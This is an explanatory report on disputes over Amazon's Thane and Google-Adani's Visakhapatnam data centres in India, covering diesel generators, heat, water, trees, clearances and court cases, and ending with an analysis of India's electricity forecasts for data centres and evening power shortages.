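Anuradha Rode, secretary of Lodha Luxuria, fears a power cut in which all 193 generators run at once. Amazon says they will mostly run for brief midday tests and that emergencies are rare. But even with brief tests, a generator would be running somewhere on the site for about three hours a day if Amazon tested each one for half an hour a month, one at a time.

Rode's scenario should be uncommon. The campus will connect directly to the high-voltage grid, so a blown transformer in a nearby street would not start its generators. They would start if the high-voltage network failed, as it did in October 2020, when much of the Mumbai region, including Thane, lost power. At full load the campus would then burn roughly 100,000 litres of diesel an hour, and residents might have their windows open because their air conditioners had stopped.

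The harm from the exhaust would depend on the engines, the filters and the height of the stacks. An India fact sheet from Amazon's cloud business describes controls that "greatly reduce" nitrogen oxide, soot and carbon monoxide (Amazon Web Services, 2026). Amazon's reply to the Thane residents does not mention these controls or give any emission figures. It also does not discuss replacing some of the generators with batteries, which NITI Aayog wants operators to do.

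Indian projects with environmental clearance file compliance reports every six months, as Amanthin does for its site in Navi Mumbai. These reports can include air quality and noise measurements. For Balkum, they would come after the generators were installed, when changing the design would be expensive.

### Heat

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. At full load, the Thane campus would release about 1,900 watts per square metre of its site, day and night, which is nearly twice the strength of the midday sun. Amazon says the heat will dissipate "without affecting the air temperature in nearby communities", but it has not published calculations to support this.

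The effect depends largely on how high the hot air rises. With the campus at full load and a light breeze of two metres a second, the air would leave the site nearly 4°C warmer if the heat stayed within 100 metres of the ground, but only about 0.4°C warmer if it mixed through the lowest kilometre. Hot air rises, so the smaller figure is probably closer for someone in the street on a sunny afternoon. The air mixes much less on a still night.

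People in tall buildings could be more exposed than people on the ground. Rode says the data centre will be up to 42 metres tall, about the height of a 14-storey block, so upper-floor flats next door could be level with its roof or just above it. Wake Up Thanekar has asked for a thermal impact assessment covering the residential areas and Thane Creek. This is one of its best requests, because engineers can model how hot air spreads around buildings before anyone installs the equipment. The result might show that Amazon is right.

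### Electricity and water

Dayanand Nene, one of Wake Up Thanekar's organisers, says that Thane already has frequent power cuts in summer and that the data centre will make them worse. Amazon replies that it will not use the local network that supplies homes and shops, because it has its own high-voltage substation. This deals with the risk of overloading the neighbourhood's cables and transformers, but according to the environmental assessment, the campus's power will still come from MSEDCL, the state-owned distribution company that also supplies the city's homes. If the region runs short of generation or of transmission lines into Mumbai, the campus and its neighbours will compete for the same power.

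Amazon also cites its investments in 53 Indian solar and wind projects, which generate over 4 million megawatt-hours a year. The Thane campus alone would use about 3 million if it ran at 80% of 422 MW. Amazon would need much more renewable power to match the consumption of all its data centres in India. Solar farms elsewhere also would not relieve a shortage in Mumbai at night.

Some residents also worry that data centres have the status of essential services and could get water and electricity first in a shortage, according to a report carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies. Amazon did not address this in its reply. The state could address the concern by publishing the order in which it would cut off customers in an emergency.

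Residents say the campus will take 12 million litres of water a day, which the petition describes as recycled water. Amazon says it will use 125,000 litres in total, with 10,000 for staff and the rest treated sewage for landscaping. It also says that none of its Indian data centres now use water for cooling, and that the Thane campus will not either. If the campus works this way, it will make almost no difference to the city's drinking water. Amazon's India fact sheet weakens this claim because it describes using water to cool the air when it is too warm outside, though that passage may be general text that Amazon uses for many countries. Wake Up Thanekar has asked for a copy of Amazon's water agreement with the corporation, which should show how much water the city has agreed to supply.

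### Trees

Amazon says its permit allows it to fell 239 trees and transplant 77, and that it has planted 2,209 more on the site. In May 2026 it sent the corporation a report with the location of each tree, and an independent specialist will check the trees' health every six months. The permit alone cannot settle Mhaske's allegation that the company cut more trees than it was allowed to. That would require comparing the stumps or earlier surveys with the permit. Nine saplings for every felled tree is a generous ratio, but young trees will take many years to give the same shade.

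### What residents were told

The petition complained of the "apparent absence of a publicly known" environmental assessment before work began. Amazon says the assessment has been on PARIVESH, the Union government's environmental clearance website, since the day it applied, and that it announced the approval in English and local-language newspapers. The protesters were quoting the assessment by July, so Amazon is right that it was available.

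The residents' argument about consultation is stronger. Hindustan Times reports that more than 1,000 people living near the site say nobody consulted them. A document on a government website mainly helps people who already know about the project, and it gives them no way to ask questions. NDTV reported that after meeting Amazon officials, residents said they still lacked answers on several points, including the project's cumulative environmental impact once its second phase is running. Wake Up Thanekar then asked for at least one public information meeting, which is a modest request for a project worth ₹45,000 crore.

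Amazon has instead described its programmes for the wider community. It is teaching science and technology to 900 students at nine schools in Thane, training more than 200 young people in computing and paying to clean up Thane Creek. These programmes may be worthwhile, but they do not reduce the noise or heat next door. Amazon also did not say in its reply how many permanent jobs the data centre will provide, although Patil and his neighbours had hoped for jobs.

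Late disclosure has also hurt people who bought homes nearby. One 46-year-old told Reuters that he chose his home for the greenery and would not have bought it if he had known about the data centre. No assessment was available to people who bought before Amazon filed its application.

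## Environmental groups against Google's data centre in Visakhapatnam

Google's opponents in Visakhapatnam dislike the data centre's location, and many also want Andhra Pradesh to stop approving any data centres until it publishes independent studies of their environmental and social effects, according to The New Indian Express' *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026). Most of the Thane campaigners, by contrast, would accept Amazon's data centre somewhere else. The national convenor of Jal Biradari ("water community") has taken Google's project to the High Court. The Human Rights Forum, a civil rights group, has gone to India's environmental court, and Green Visakha, a local environmental organisation, has led marches and public meetings.

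### Three sites in Adani's name

Google announced the project in October 2025 as a $15 billion "AI hub" with about 1 GW of data centres. The Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate, is building it through AdaniConneX, a joint venture with the American company EdgeConneX. The telecom operator Bharti Airtel is the other partner. The state first allotted 480 acres and later 601.4, in the names of three companies that Adani Infra owns, according to The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*. The acreages and capacities below come mainly from *Oppose Setting up of 6.5 GW AI Data Centers in Visakhapatnam*, on the opponents' campaign website, Stop Dirty Data Centers. The acreages add up to the state's total.

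| Site | Land | Stated capacity | Environmental clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarluvada, Visakhapatnam district | 266.6 acres | 1 GW | 18 April 2026 |
| Rambilli, Anakapalli district | 174.8 acres | 1 GW | 18 April 2026 |
| Adavivaram-Mudasarlova, Visakhapatnam | 160 acres | 512 MW | 10 June 2026 |

The three capacities come to 2.5 GW, far more than Google announced. The Human Rights Forum examined the clearance orders for Tarluvada and Rambilli, and its *Suspend Environmental Clearances to Hyperscale Data Parks* (2026) puts the two sites' combined demand on the grid at 1,626 MW. At a PUE of 1.4, that would run about 1,160 MW of computers, slightly more than 1 GW at these two sites alone. Google may intend to use only part of the capacity, but neither the company nor the state seems to have explained the difference.

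Construction began in April 2026. By early August, earthmovers had stripped a hillside to red earth and cut it into terraces, according to *Google's $19 billion India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). In October the High Court heard that work on the site in the case was still limited to demolition, levelling, tree cutting and building a boundary wall. Google expects to start operating in 2028.

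### Clearance in nine days

Adani's companies applied for environmental clearance for Tarluvada and Rambilli on 9 April. A state expert committee discussed the applications the next day, and the State Environment Impact Assessment Authority approved both on 18 April, ten days before the foundation ceremony. E.A.S. Sarma, a retired senior civil servant, told The News Minute that this left the committee little time for a meaningful appraisal.

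The authority could move quickly because it treated the data centres as ordinary building projects. These fall under Category B2, which requires neither a full environmental impact assessment nor a public hearing. The category covers buildings with less than 150,000 square metres of floor space, and Tarluvada and Rambilli each have around 149,000. The state's Advocate General told the High Court that the classification is correct and that state authorities were therefore entitled to decide.

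The state may well be right about the law, and even the Human Rights Forum concedes that officials may have followed the letter of it. But floor space is a poor guide to a data centre's effect on its surroundings. Based on the figures in the clearances, the two parks would draw about 5,500 watts per square metre of floor, where an office block might draw less than 100. They would also have about 354 diesel generators and store 2.5 million litres of diesel. The Forum wants the Union environment ministry to create a separate category for data centres, which would address the problem better than arguing over whether they are buildings.

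Adani's companies hold the clearances, and a lawyer for the High Court petitioner said that Google's name does not appear anywhere in them. The News Minute reported conditions covering waste, effluent treatment, solar panels on a third of the roof and trees along the approach roads. The reported conditions do not include air cooling, which is Google's main answer to fears about water. Unless the full orders or a contract require air cooling, residents have to rely on Google's assurance that it will be used.

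The Forum also alleges that workers began levelling ground and felling trees at Adavivaram in February, four months before the site had clearance. The News Minute's *HRF challenges legality of Adani Google Vizag data centre* reported in May that the project there still lacked clearance. The state and Adani do not appear to have answered the allegation directly. Dated satellite images could largely settle whether work began before clearance.

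### A city that is already short of water

Visakhapatnam needs 480 million litres of water a day but receives 410 million, according to government figures. The shortfall is about 15%, and rationing is common in the city of 2.5 million people. Raja Rama Mohan Roy, the founder of Green Visakha, objects that the state has nevertheless promised the data centres "guaranteed" water for 20 years.

Google says it will use "advanced air cooling to protect vital local water resources". The state told Reuters that the data centres would use no water meant for homes or villages. According to South First's *Andhra Minister Nara Lokesh claims 'misinformation campaign' against data centres* (2026), Nara Lokesh, the state's IT minister, told the Assembly in August that dedicated pipelines would supply the data centres from the industrial allocation of the Polavaram project, a dam and canal scheme on the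 Godavari river.

Officials have given very different estimates of how much water that will be. Ministers give annual figures in thousand million cubic feet (TMC), and the table converts these to MLD. One TMC is 28.3 billion litres. Jacob reports Chief Minister Chandrababu Naidu's estimate in *Water shortage won't hinder Visakhapatnam data centre growth*.

| Estimate | Data centres covered | Water needed | Per GW |
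|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances, April 2026 | Tarluvada and Rambilli, 2 GW | 0.5 MLD | 0.25 MLD |
| Stop Dirty Data Centers | All planned near the city, 8 GW | 200 MLD | 25 MLD |
| Lokesh, August 2026 (3 TMC a year) | 6.5 GW | 233 MLD | 36 MLD |
| Naidu, November 2026 (3.5 TMC a year) | Over 6 GW | 271 MLD | up to 45 MLD |

The campaigners assumed one litre for every kilowatt-hour, so their estimate of water use per gigawatt is lower than that of the ministers who accuse them of spreading misinformation. Lokesh's figure was for "current technology", so it probably assumes that many of the data centres will use evaporative cooling. If Google's data centres use air cooling instead, the clearances are a better guide to their water consumption, and the project would add less than 1% to the city's shortfall. The larger figures matter for the rest of the 6.5 GW that the state wants.

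AdaniConneX's side says its three sites would use less fresh water than an Olympic swimming pool holds, according to Business Standard's *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, limit freshwater use* (2026), which relies on project details and unnamed sources. The article doesn't specify a period. The claim is plausible for a day's use but cannot be right for a year's, because the clearances allow Tarluvada and Rambilli 446,000 litres of fresh water a day, enough to fill one such pool in under six days and about 65 in a year.

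Under the April clearances, the water will come from the state's Rural Water Supply and Sanitation Department, which is hard to reconcile with the later promise to use no rural water. The amount is trivial for a large city, but it would supply about 8,000 villagers at India's rural norm of 55 litres a person a day. The state may have changed its plan since April, in which case it could amend the clearances to name the new source.

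Polavaram could in principle supply enough water to make the dispute unnecessary. Naidu says the project can bring the city up to 100 TMC a year, while the current shortfall is about 0.9 TMC. He expects it to operate by March 2027. Lokesh said in August that the system to carry drinking water to Visakhapatnam would take up to 18 months, or until about February 2028. Google expects to start operating its data centre that year. The state is also counting on a company's 100 MLD desalination plant.

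Human Rights Forum's *AP IT Minister's Defence of Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (2026) asks how much Polavaram water the state has formally set aside for data centres, who will pay for the pipelines, and whether farms and homes will come first in a drought. It argues that to rely on a separate pipe is to "confuse the plumbing with the politics of water". The objection is fair, because a separate pipe protects households only if there is enough water for both pipes. The Forum also has reason to doubt the timetable, since the state sanctioned another Godavari scheme for the region in 2009 and its own survey for 2024–25 put physical progress at 0.27%.

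Lokesh has asked why nobody protests against thermal power stations, which he says use nearly ten times as much water as a data centre of the same capacity. But Naidu said in November that thermal power would help meet the new demand for electricity in the short term, according to Mint's *Blackstone-backed AirTrunk proposes ₹1.03 lakh crore investment in two data centre campuses*. The water those stations use to supply data centres should count towards the data centres' footprint, which weakens Lokesh's comparison.

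### The reservoir below the site

The Adavivaram-Mudasarlova site is 120 metres from the Mudasarlova reservoir, one of the city's sources of drinking water, according to Human Rights Forum's *Rescind Environmental Clearance for Vizag Hyperscale Data Center at Adavivaram-Mudasarlova*. The Forum mainly objects that the clearance does not account for the reservoir's catchment. Boddu Ganga Rao, a former city councillor who is challenging the clearance, says the site lies immediately uphill of the reservoir and that excavation could block seven streams (Thyagarajan, 2026, *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance*).

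The state says the data centre will not draw water from the reservoir, and AdaniConneX's side says it will treat wastewater on site and release none into the reservoir. These promises are useful but don't address the complaint, because bulldozers can still fill streams during construction and rain can wash loose soil downhill. Only a study of how water drains across the site could show how serious the risk is, and Ganga Rao says the authority approved the project without an independent one.

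A similar argument concerns the hill at Tarluvada. The clearance places nearly 90% of the site within the Pedda Chukka Konda Reserve Forest, but relies on a national survey map that shows no forest there. The local forest officer issued a no-objection certificate. Sarma argues that a map alone cannot prove that land is not legally forest. The state ought to explain the conflicting records, since workers are already cutting into the hill.

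### The sanctuary 860 metres away

Leopards and pangolins live in the Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary. The Adavivaram site is 860 metres from the sanctuary according to the High Court petition, and 750 metres according to Ganga Rao's appeal. The site is also 470 metres from the edge of the protected zone around the sanctuary, according to the appeal. Tarluvada is 1.53 km from the sanctuary, according to the clearance.

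The opponents say that a project so close to a sanctuary belongs in Category A, which would require a stricter appraisal by the Union government. Sarma cites a condition that applies within 10 km of a protected area. The state says the site is farther away than the law requires. The 110-metre difference between the petitioners' measurements is therefore unimportant. The courts have to decide whether the distance condition applies to a project the state has classed as a building.

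In an order on 17 April, the state's IT department promised that the government would "facilitate" any necessary clearances connected with the sanctuary and with a naval submarine base near Rambilli, which makes the state's position look less settled. The department used the words "as applicable", so it did not admit that the project needed wildlife clearance. But it committed the government to helping the developer obtain approvals that officials were supposed to consider on their merits.

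Google promises sound-dampening measures so that it will be "a quiet, unobtrusive neighbour". These may work well once the data centre opens, but the High Court petition also complains of heavy construction, and enclosures around cooling fans will not reduce the noise of excavators during the years of building.

### Temple land and farmland

The 160 acres at Adavivaram belong to the Simhachalam Devasthanam, the trust that runs a major Hindu temple in Visakhapatnam. Bolisetty Satyanarayana, the Jal Biradari convenor, says the trust cannot part with the land without the High Court's permission and should get it back. The state replies that the land has not been transferred. The temple authorities leased it to the state's industrial infrastructure corporation for about ₹26 crore a year, and the corporation then leased it to Adani's company, according to The News Minute (2026).

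The temple still owns the land under a lease, and the rent is substantial, at about ₹16 lakh an acre each year. But a data centre could occupy the land for decades, so the lease's length and terms matter as much as what the state calls the deal. Satyanarayana's lawyer also questions how quickly the deal was made, as Adani formed the company on 3 February 2026 and had the land within weeks.

Chandala Sadamma, a 50-year-old farmer, received more than $82,000 for two acres where she grew mangoes and cashews. She told AFP that the company took the land "without showing any respect" and that she feels like crying when she sees the bare earth. The state says it has paid compensation and is building new houses for people who lived on the site. Alexander Smith, Google's head of infrastructure and energy for the region, says the company has "an obligation to be a good neighbour".

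Sadamma's payment comes to roughly ₹38 lakh an acre, less than two and a half years of the temple's rent for the same area. The two plots may differ greatly in value, so this does not prove that she was underpaid, but it shows how much better a landowner can do by keeping the land and renting it out. Houses and a single payment also do not replace an orchard's yearly income, and Tarluvada and Rambilli together are expected to have only 1,225 permanent jobs, according to the clearance documents.

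### The High Court case

Satyanarayana has petitioned the court to stop construction until the government has carried out comprehensive environmental studies. The New Indian Express' *PIL filed in Andhra Pradesh HC against allotment of temple land* (1 July 2026) describes what appears to be the same petition, in which the petitioner also asks the court to cancel the land allotment and the environmental clearance. The petition is a public interest litigation, which Indians can bring on behalf of the public without having suffered a loss themselves.

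On 3 August the High Court asked the state to answer the allegations. At the next hearing, on 24 August, Satyanarayana's lawyer, Virag Gupta, asked for an interim order to freeze work on the site. He argued that the clearance covered only the building, not the operation of a data centre. Chief Justice Lisa Gill and Justice Challa Gunaranjan did not grant the freeze. They told the state to make sure the work had all necessary permissions and said that "environmental clearances cannot be given a go by", according to Mint's *HC asks Andhra govt to check if Google-Adani data centre has legal*. They also asked for one reply from all the departments involved.

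*Google-Adani data centre will not affect environment* (Pratap, 2026) reported that the state's lawyer assured the judges the state was exercising "care and caution" and staying within the law. The assurance contained no new evidence on water or wildlife. *PIL In AP High Court Challenges Google-Adani Data Centre Project At Visakhapatnam* (Verma, 2026) reported that by mid-September the case was before Gill and a different second judge, Balaji Medamalli, and that the state was still relying on the steps it said it had taken to protect the environment.

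In the latest reported order, from 6 October, the court allowed Adani's company to continue work "at its own risk and cost" and said that any money it invests in the meantime will not strengthen its legal position, according to Mint's *Work on Google-Adani data centre can continue at developer's own risk*. Without such a warning, a developer can argue that stopping a half-finished building would waste too much money.

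The order leaves the court free to rule against the project later, but does not stop work on the hillside. If the petitioner wins in a year, the judges can cancel a lease or a clearance, but they cannot quickly restore mature trees or a buried stream. A Finnish authority was stricter, and recently ordered work at two other Google sites to stop until the company had completed mandatory environmental assessments. The Andhra Pradesh order also names only the company that holds the Adavivaram site. Separate Adani companies hold the Tarluvada and Rambilli sites, so the order's warning may not apply to them.

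### The other cases

The Human Rights Forum has three cases at the National Green Tribunal, the environmental court, and Ganga Rao has a separate appeal there. Gurumoorthy, an MP, is challenging 99-paise land allotments in the High Court. Lokesh accused him of attacking the Google project, but Gurumoorthy told The News Minute that he cites Google's 480 acres only as an example and does not want the court to cancel that allotment.

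| Case | Court | What it asks for | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satyanarayana | High Court | A halt until the government completes environmental studies; return of the temple land | 6 October: work may continue at the developer's risk |
| Human Rights Forum (three cases) | National Green Tribunal | A halt, because the state did not properly assess the use of a rural drinking-water scheme | Pending in August |
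| Ganga Rao | National Green Tribunal | Reversal of the 10 June clearance for Adavivaram-Mudasarlova | Tribunal sought the Union government's reply; hearing set for 26 October |
| Gurumoorthy | High Court | An end to the policies behind 99-paise land, and cancellation of allotments under them | March: no interim order |

Ganga Rao's appeal may be the greatest threat to the project. It challenges one clearance on specific grounds, including the category, the streams and the forest permission, and a specialist tribunal with an expert member will hear it. Satyanarayana's petition is broader and includes weaker points, such as the complaint that the data centres will not store Indian data. This has no obvious bearing on whether the clearance is lawful, though it may be true of much of their business.

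### The protests in October

On 14 October, the first anniversary of the state's agreement with Google, about 200 people, most of them in black, marched through Visakhapatnam (Vizag) in heavy rain. Green Visakha organised the march and called it a "Black Day for Vizag". It ended with a street play, *Datasura Vadhanam* (roughly "The Slaying of the Data Demon"), in which a data centre divides people by promising them jobs. The account in Mint's *Why is Green Visakha demanding a halt* (2026) draws on a report in The Hindu.

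Green Visakha demanded that the state cancel every permission for AI data centres in Visakhapatnam and Anakapalli districts, stop work at Tarluvada and Adavivaram, and publish a white paper detailing its agreements. The group had demanded less at an earlier meeting, where speakers said they supported investment but wanted an independent review of all the projects together, according to Free Press Journal's *Vizag's 6,500MW AI Data Centre Push* (2026).

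The group also complained that the state had ignored NITI Aayog's evaluation framework when it approved the projects. This does not show wrongdoing, because the framework is voluntary and came out months after the state granted the clearances in April and June.

The framework is more useful to Green Visakha as a standard for judging what the state did. NITI Aayog wants states to plan for whole clusters of data centres, but the Human Rights Forum says nobody has studied the combined effect of the projects around Visakhapatnam. Classification under the building category also exempted the developers from a public hearing. The state could still apply the framework to later phases of Google's project and to the other companies now seeking land.

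A white paper is the easiest of the demands to meet. The Forum says officials have cited confidentiality and non-disclosure agreements in response to its requests under India's Right to Information Act. The state told Reuters that protests are people's "democratic right" and offered to provide "factual clarifications". Yet The News Minute's *HRF condemns Vizag police curbs on campaigns against hyperscale data centres* (2026) reports that in August the state's police were preventing left-wing parties and citizens' groups from campaigning against the data centres, and the government was trying to restrict social media posts.

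Green Visakha planned to question candidates about data centres before the local elections of 4 and 5 November. Meenakshi and Singaravel (2026) reported in *From US midterms to AP local body polls* that two farmers won ward seats as independents after campaigning against a data centre that Reliance, another Indian conglomerate, plans in nearby Bhogapuram. Their victories show that opposition can win votes close to a proposed site, but two wards are a poor guide to opinion in a city of 2.5 million. Naidu said of Google's project that month, "At this stage, there is no going back," but added that neither he nor the company would compromise on the public interest.

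## How much electricity data centres will need and whether the grid can supply it

Residents of Thane expect Amazon's data centre to bring more power cuts, while Union officials say data centres will remain a small part of India's electricity demand. Both could be right, because a campus that uses a tiny share of the country's electricity can still overload the lines into one city. Official forecasts do little to settle how much electricity data centres will need, because the Power Ministry's highest figure for 2031–32 is nearly five times its lowest.

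### The official forecasts

In February 2025 the Ministry of Power (2025) told the Rajya Sabha that upcoming data centres would need 5.64 GW by 2031–32. By December it expected 13.56 GW, according to KNN India. Business Standard reported that the ministry gave a parliamentary committee a rounded version of that figure and a forecast of 16.4 GW for 2040. In July 2026 the ministry told Parliament that AI data centres would add 26.3 GW by 2031–32.

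| Figure | Who gave it | Target year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 GW | Power Ministry, February 2025 | 2031–32 | Demand from upcoming data centres |
| 13.6 GW | Power Ministry, from December 2025 | 2031–32 | Load of all data centres |
| 16.4 GW | Power Ministry, to the committee | 2040 | Load of all data centres |
| 17 GW | CEA, reported in August 2026 | 2031–32 | Demand from data centres, method unstated |
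| 26.3 GW | Power Ministry, July 2026 | 2031–32 | Extra load from projects proposed in 11 states |
| 24–26 GW | Head of the CEA, October 2026 | None given | Figures he had heard at a conference that day |
| 4–5 GW | MeitY's top civil servant | Within five years | Power that data centres will use |

Officials based the 26.3 GW figure on projects that developers have proposed to states, according to The Indian Express' *AI data centres to add 26.3 GW load by 2031-32*. Developers had applied to connect about 17 GW of this to the grid but had not yet applied for the other 9.3 GW, according to Financial Express' *India’s power demand rises as data centres seek 26.3 GW*. The CEA's own forecast, which Indian Infrastructure reported in August, is also about 17 GW. The CEA may have counted only projects with grid applications, but no official seems to have confirmed this.

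In October, the CEA's head, Ghanshyam Prasad, told The Tribune's news agency that he was repeating "what has been said today" at the conference, where the power secretary had spoken of 26 GW over six years, so his statement was not a separate forecast.

The ministry's figure for 2040 is hard to accept as a forecast because it implies growth of more than 12 GW by 2032 and then less than 3 GW over the next eight years. The ministry probably counted projects it already knew about, and few developers propose a campus ten years ahead.

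MeitY's estimate is the lowest. Its top civil servant told a different committee that data centres were using 1,020 MW, and that this could double within two years and reach 4–5 GW within five, according to ThePrint's *India data centres consume Himachal-sized chunk of power, set to match Jharkhand*. Part of the gap arises because MeitY was estimating consumption while the Power Ministry was adding up requests. But both figures could be right only if developers built everything they have proposed and left four-fifths of it idle, so the two ministries must also disagree about how many projects will open.

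### Why requests exceed what gets built

A developer that wants one 500 MW campus can request power in Maharashtra, Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu while it compares their incentives. If all three states report the request, the national total rises by 1,500 MW, even though only one of them will get the campus. Nobody seems to have published a count of such duplicates. But the states' own totals suggest that many proposals overlap or are speculative, because the figures for two states together exceed the ministry's total for 11 states. Maharashtra has 23.8 GW of large projects under discussion or development, and Andhra Pradesh is planning a network for more than 15 GW of data centres by 2034, according to *AP Unveils Power Roadmap to Support 15GW Data Centre Demand* (Ilyas, 2026).

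Campuses also fill slowly, but developers ask for the load they will need once every hall is full. A 1 GW campus that opened in early 2028 and added 150 MW a year would need at most 600 MW by the end of 2031.

Engineers size each grid connection for the hottest day with every server busy. India had about 1.6 GW of IT capacity at the end of 2025, which would draw roughly 2.2 GW from the grid at full load, assuming a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.4. The 1,020 MW in use is a little under half of that.

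Builders would have to add capacity much faster to meet the July forecast. The highest count of new capacity for the first half of 2026 is 258 MW, a pace equivalent to about 0.7 GW of grid load a year. Adding 26.3 GW by March 2032 would take about 4.6 GW a year, more than six times that pace.

There is a case for the higher forecasts. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects capacity to grow from 2.2 GW in 2025 to 12 GW in 2030, according to Business Standard's *AI data centres to add 26.3 GW to India's power demand*. That is about 40% a year, and capacity would reach 23.5 GW in 2032 if the rate held. Growth at a steady percentage rate adds less capacity in the early years, so the modest additions of early 2026 don't rule out these forecasts.

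Grid connection applications are still a better guide to demand than proposals. If developers built all 17 GW they had applied for and used 70% of it, they would draw 12 GW on average. With MeitY's estimate as the lower end, an average draw of 5 to 12 GW in 2032 looks more realistic than 26 GW.

### From gigawatts to a share of India's electricity

Planners convert a forecast of maximum load into yearly energy use by multiplying it by the hours in a year and by a load factor, which is the average load as a share of the maximum. The table below uses load factors of 50%, close to the current figure for Indian data centres, and 80%, a plausible figure for a busy AI campus.

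Data centres' shares of electricity demand also depend on how much everyone else uses. India needed 1,707.5 billion units in 2025–26, according to the Ministry of Power's *Rising Electricity Demand* (2026). Construction World's *AI and Data Centres Could Raise India's Peak Power Demand* reports government projections of 3,365 billion units in 2035–36. Growth at a constant annual rate between those figures would give about 2,570 billion units in 2031–32.

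| Load in 2031–32 | Energy at 50% load factor | Energy at 80% load factor | Share of India's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 GW | 60 billion units | 95 billion units | 2.3–3.7% |
| 17 GW | 74 billion units | 119 billion units | 2.9–4.6% |
| 26.3 GW | 115 billion units | 184 billion units | 4.5–7.2% |

NITI Aayog member Abhay Karandikar estimated that data centres' share of India's electricity use would rise from about 0.5% to between 1% and 2% over the next decade or so, Webindia123 reported. His starting figure is sound, since data centres drawing a steady 1,020 MW would use 0.52% of the electricity India needed in 2025–26.

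His upper figure of 2% is too low to match the Power Ministry's forecasts. In 2035–36, 2% would be 67 billion units, an average draw of 7.7 GW. At a load factor of 80%, that would require 9.6 GW of data centres, little more than a third of the 26.3 GW that the ministry expects in 2031–32. The forecast of 13.6 GW is consistent with his figure only if the centres run at just over half their capacity and developers build almost nothing after 2032.

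Karandikar's range agrees better with MeitY's estimate, but the timing differs. A draw of 4–5 GW in 2030–31 would be 1.5–1.8% of India's electricity, so data centres would reach his upper figure in about half the time he allowed. Deloitte, which helped to write NITI Aayog's framework, expects 2.5–3%, with capacity of 8–10 GW in 2030. Wood Mackenzie predicts 7% by 2040, but it seems to assume a smaller total demand than the government does. Its forecast of 200 billion units would be under 6% of the electricity the government expects India to need as early as 2035–36.

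An average draw of 5 to 12 GW would be about 1.7–4.1% of the total in 2031–32. Karandikar's 2% is therefore a reasonable low estimate for the early 2030s, but it is too low to serve as an upper limit for the mid-2030s. His broader point holds, because even at 4% data centres would use far less electricity than factories, homes or farms.

### The case that the grid can cope

India added a record 64.7 GW of generating capacity in 2025–26, and supply that year fell only 0.03% short of the electricity consumers needed. In May 2026 the country met a record peak demand of 270.8 GW. Peak demand has tended to be lower than forecast. The government expected a peak of 270 GW in 2025–26, but mild weather kept it lower. The CEA forecasts a peak of 289 GW for 2026–27, well above the highest demand recorded by October.

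The CEA expects peak demand to reach 388 GW in 2031–32, 99 GW more than its forecast for this year. Even if developers built the full 26.3 GW and ran it at 80% of capacity, data centres would account for only about a fifth of that increase. India has to build most of the new power stations anyway, for air conditioners, factories and electric vehicles.

Much of the power capacity India is building can supply electricity after dark. In mid-2026 companies were building 47.5 GW of coal-fired capacity, 13.4 GW of hydropower, 8 GW of nuclear power, 15.8 GW of batteries and 15.9 GW of pumped storage, which uses spare power to pump water uphill and releases it through turbines later. The total is about 100 GW, almost exactly the expected rise in peak demand.

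That leaves very little margin for delay. By the end of January 2026, companies had commissioned 8.8 GW of coal-fired capacity, against a target of 12.9 GW for the financial year ending that March. The batteries under construction can run at full power for less than three hours, and the pumped storage for six.

It is also unclear how much data centre demand the CEA included in its 388 GW forecast, which comes from a review of its previous national demand survey. Prasad's assurance that the authority has already planned for data centres does not settle this, because the ministry is still revising its projections. If the forecast includes only a few gigawatts for data centres, the peak could be 10 or 20 GW higher than forecast.

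### After sunset

Yearly totals don't show the hours when India is short of power. On 30 September 2026 the grid met demand of 248 GW during the day with no shortage. That evening, demand was lower, at 235 GW, but supply fell 3.4 GW short, according to Singh (2026) in *Electricity shortage rises fivefold in September, remains low in volume*. Solar power, which is not generated after dark, accounts for the difference. It made up 44.6 GW of the capacity India added in its record year.

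India's electricity shortage in September totalled 544 million units, five times as much as in August. That was about 0.3% of the 162 billion units India consumed, though Singh puts it at 0.6% of demand. The worst evening deficit exceeded 7 GW, according to Financial Express' *Hydro slump pushes thermal back into play* (2026).

Electricity supply was also tight in October. Power secretary Pankaj Agarwal said there were days when "we could barely meet the demand during the evening peak", although there was a surplus during solar hours (Business Standard, 2026). *Power shortage in India* (Rai, 2026) reports that nine states and territories asked the Centre for extra power, especially at night. They included Maharashtra and Andhra Pradesh, which are competing hardest for data centres. The Centre usually keeps 14–15 GW for such emergencies, but it had already allocated much of it. Tamil Nadu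 agreed to pay up to ₹37 a unit for evening power, more than seven times the average exchange price in September.

Data centres did not cause this shortage. They draw about 1 GW, while the monsoon brought 15% less rain than normal and hydropower output from June to October fell by 16%, according to Business Today's *Why is El Niño 2026 a crucial case for India’s thermal assets?* (2026). Farmers ran more irrigation pumps in the dry weather, and coal stocks at power stations fell to 19 million tonnes, from 47 million a year earlier. In a wetter year, the grid might have comfortably met demand on the same evenings.

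Bad weather is only part of the explanation. In 2024 Nikit Abhyankar and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted that India would be 15–20 GW short in the evenings by 2027 even if it added 100 GW of renewable capacity, according to The Hindu's *Power cuts in India to rise by 2027*. They recommended building batteries alongside the solar farms. The deficit in September 2026 was less than half as large as they had predicted, but it came in the evening, as they had warned.

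Data centres add to demand in these hours. An extra 5 GW of average draw, near the bottom of the realistic range for 2032, would equal about 70% of September's worst deficit. The same steady demand helps at noon by using solar power that might otherwise be wasted.

The Power Ministry says the 26.3 GW of data centres will run mainly on renewable energy. At a load factor of 80%, they would use about 340 million units during the 16 hours a day without useful sun. All the batteries and pumped storage under construction could hold 138 million units, enough to run the data centres for six and a half hours if no other customer used any of it. Wind farms and dams also generate at night, so storage would not have to meet all of the demand.

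Coal may have to cover part of the gap. Prasad told reporters that storage was "not an issue". In the same week, he said rising demand could require substantially more coal-fired capacity than the CEA had projected, according to IANS's *India's rapid power demand sparks need for additional coal generation* (2026). The existing plan already raises coal capacity from about 231 GW to 315 GW by 2035–36.

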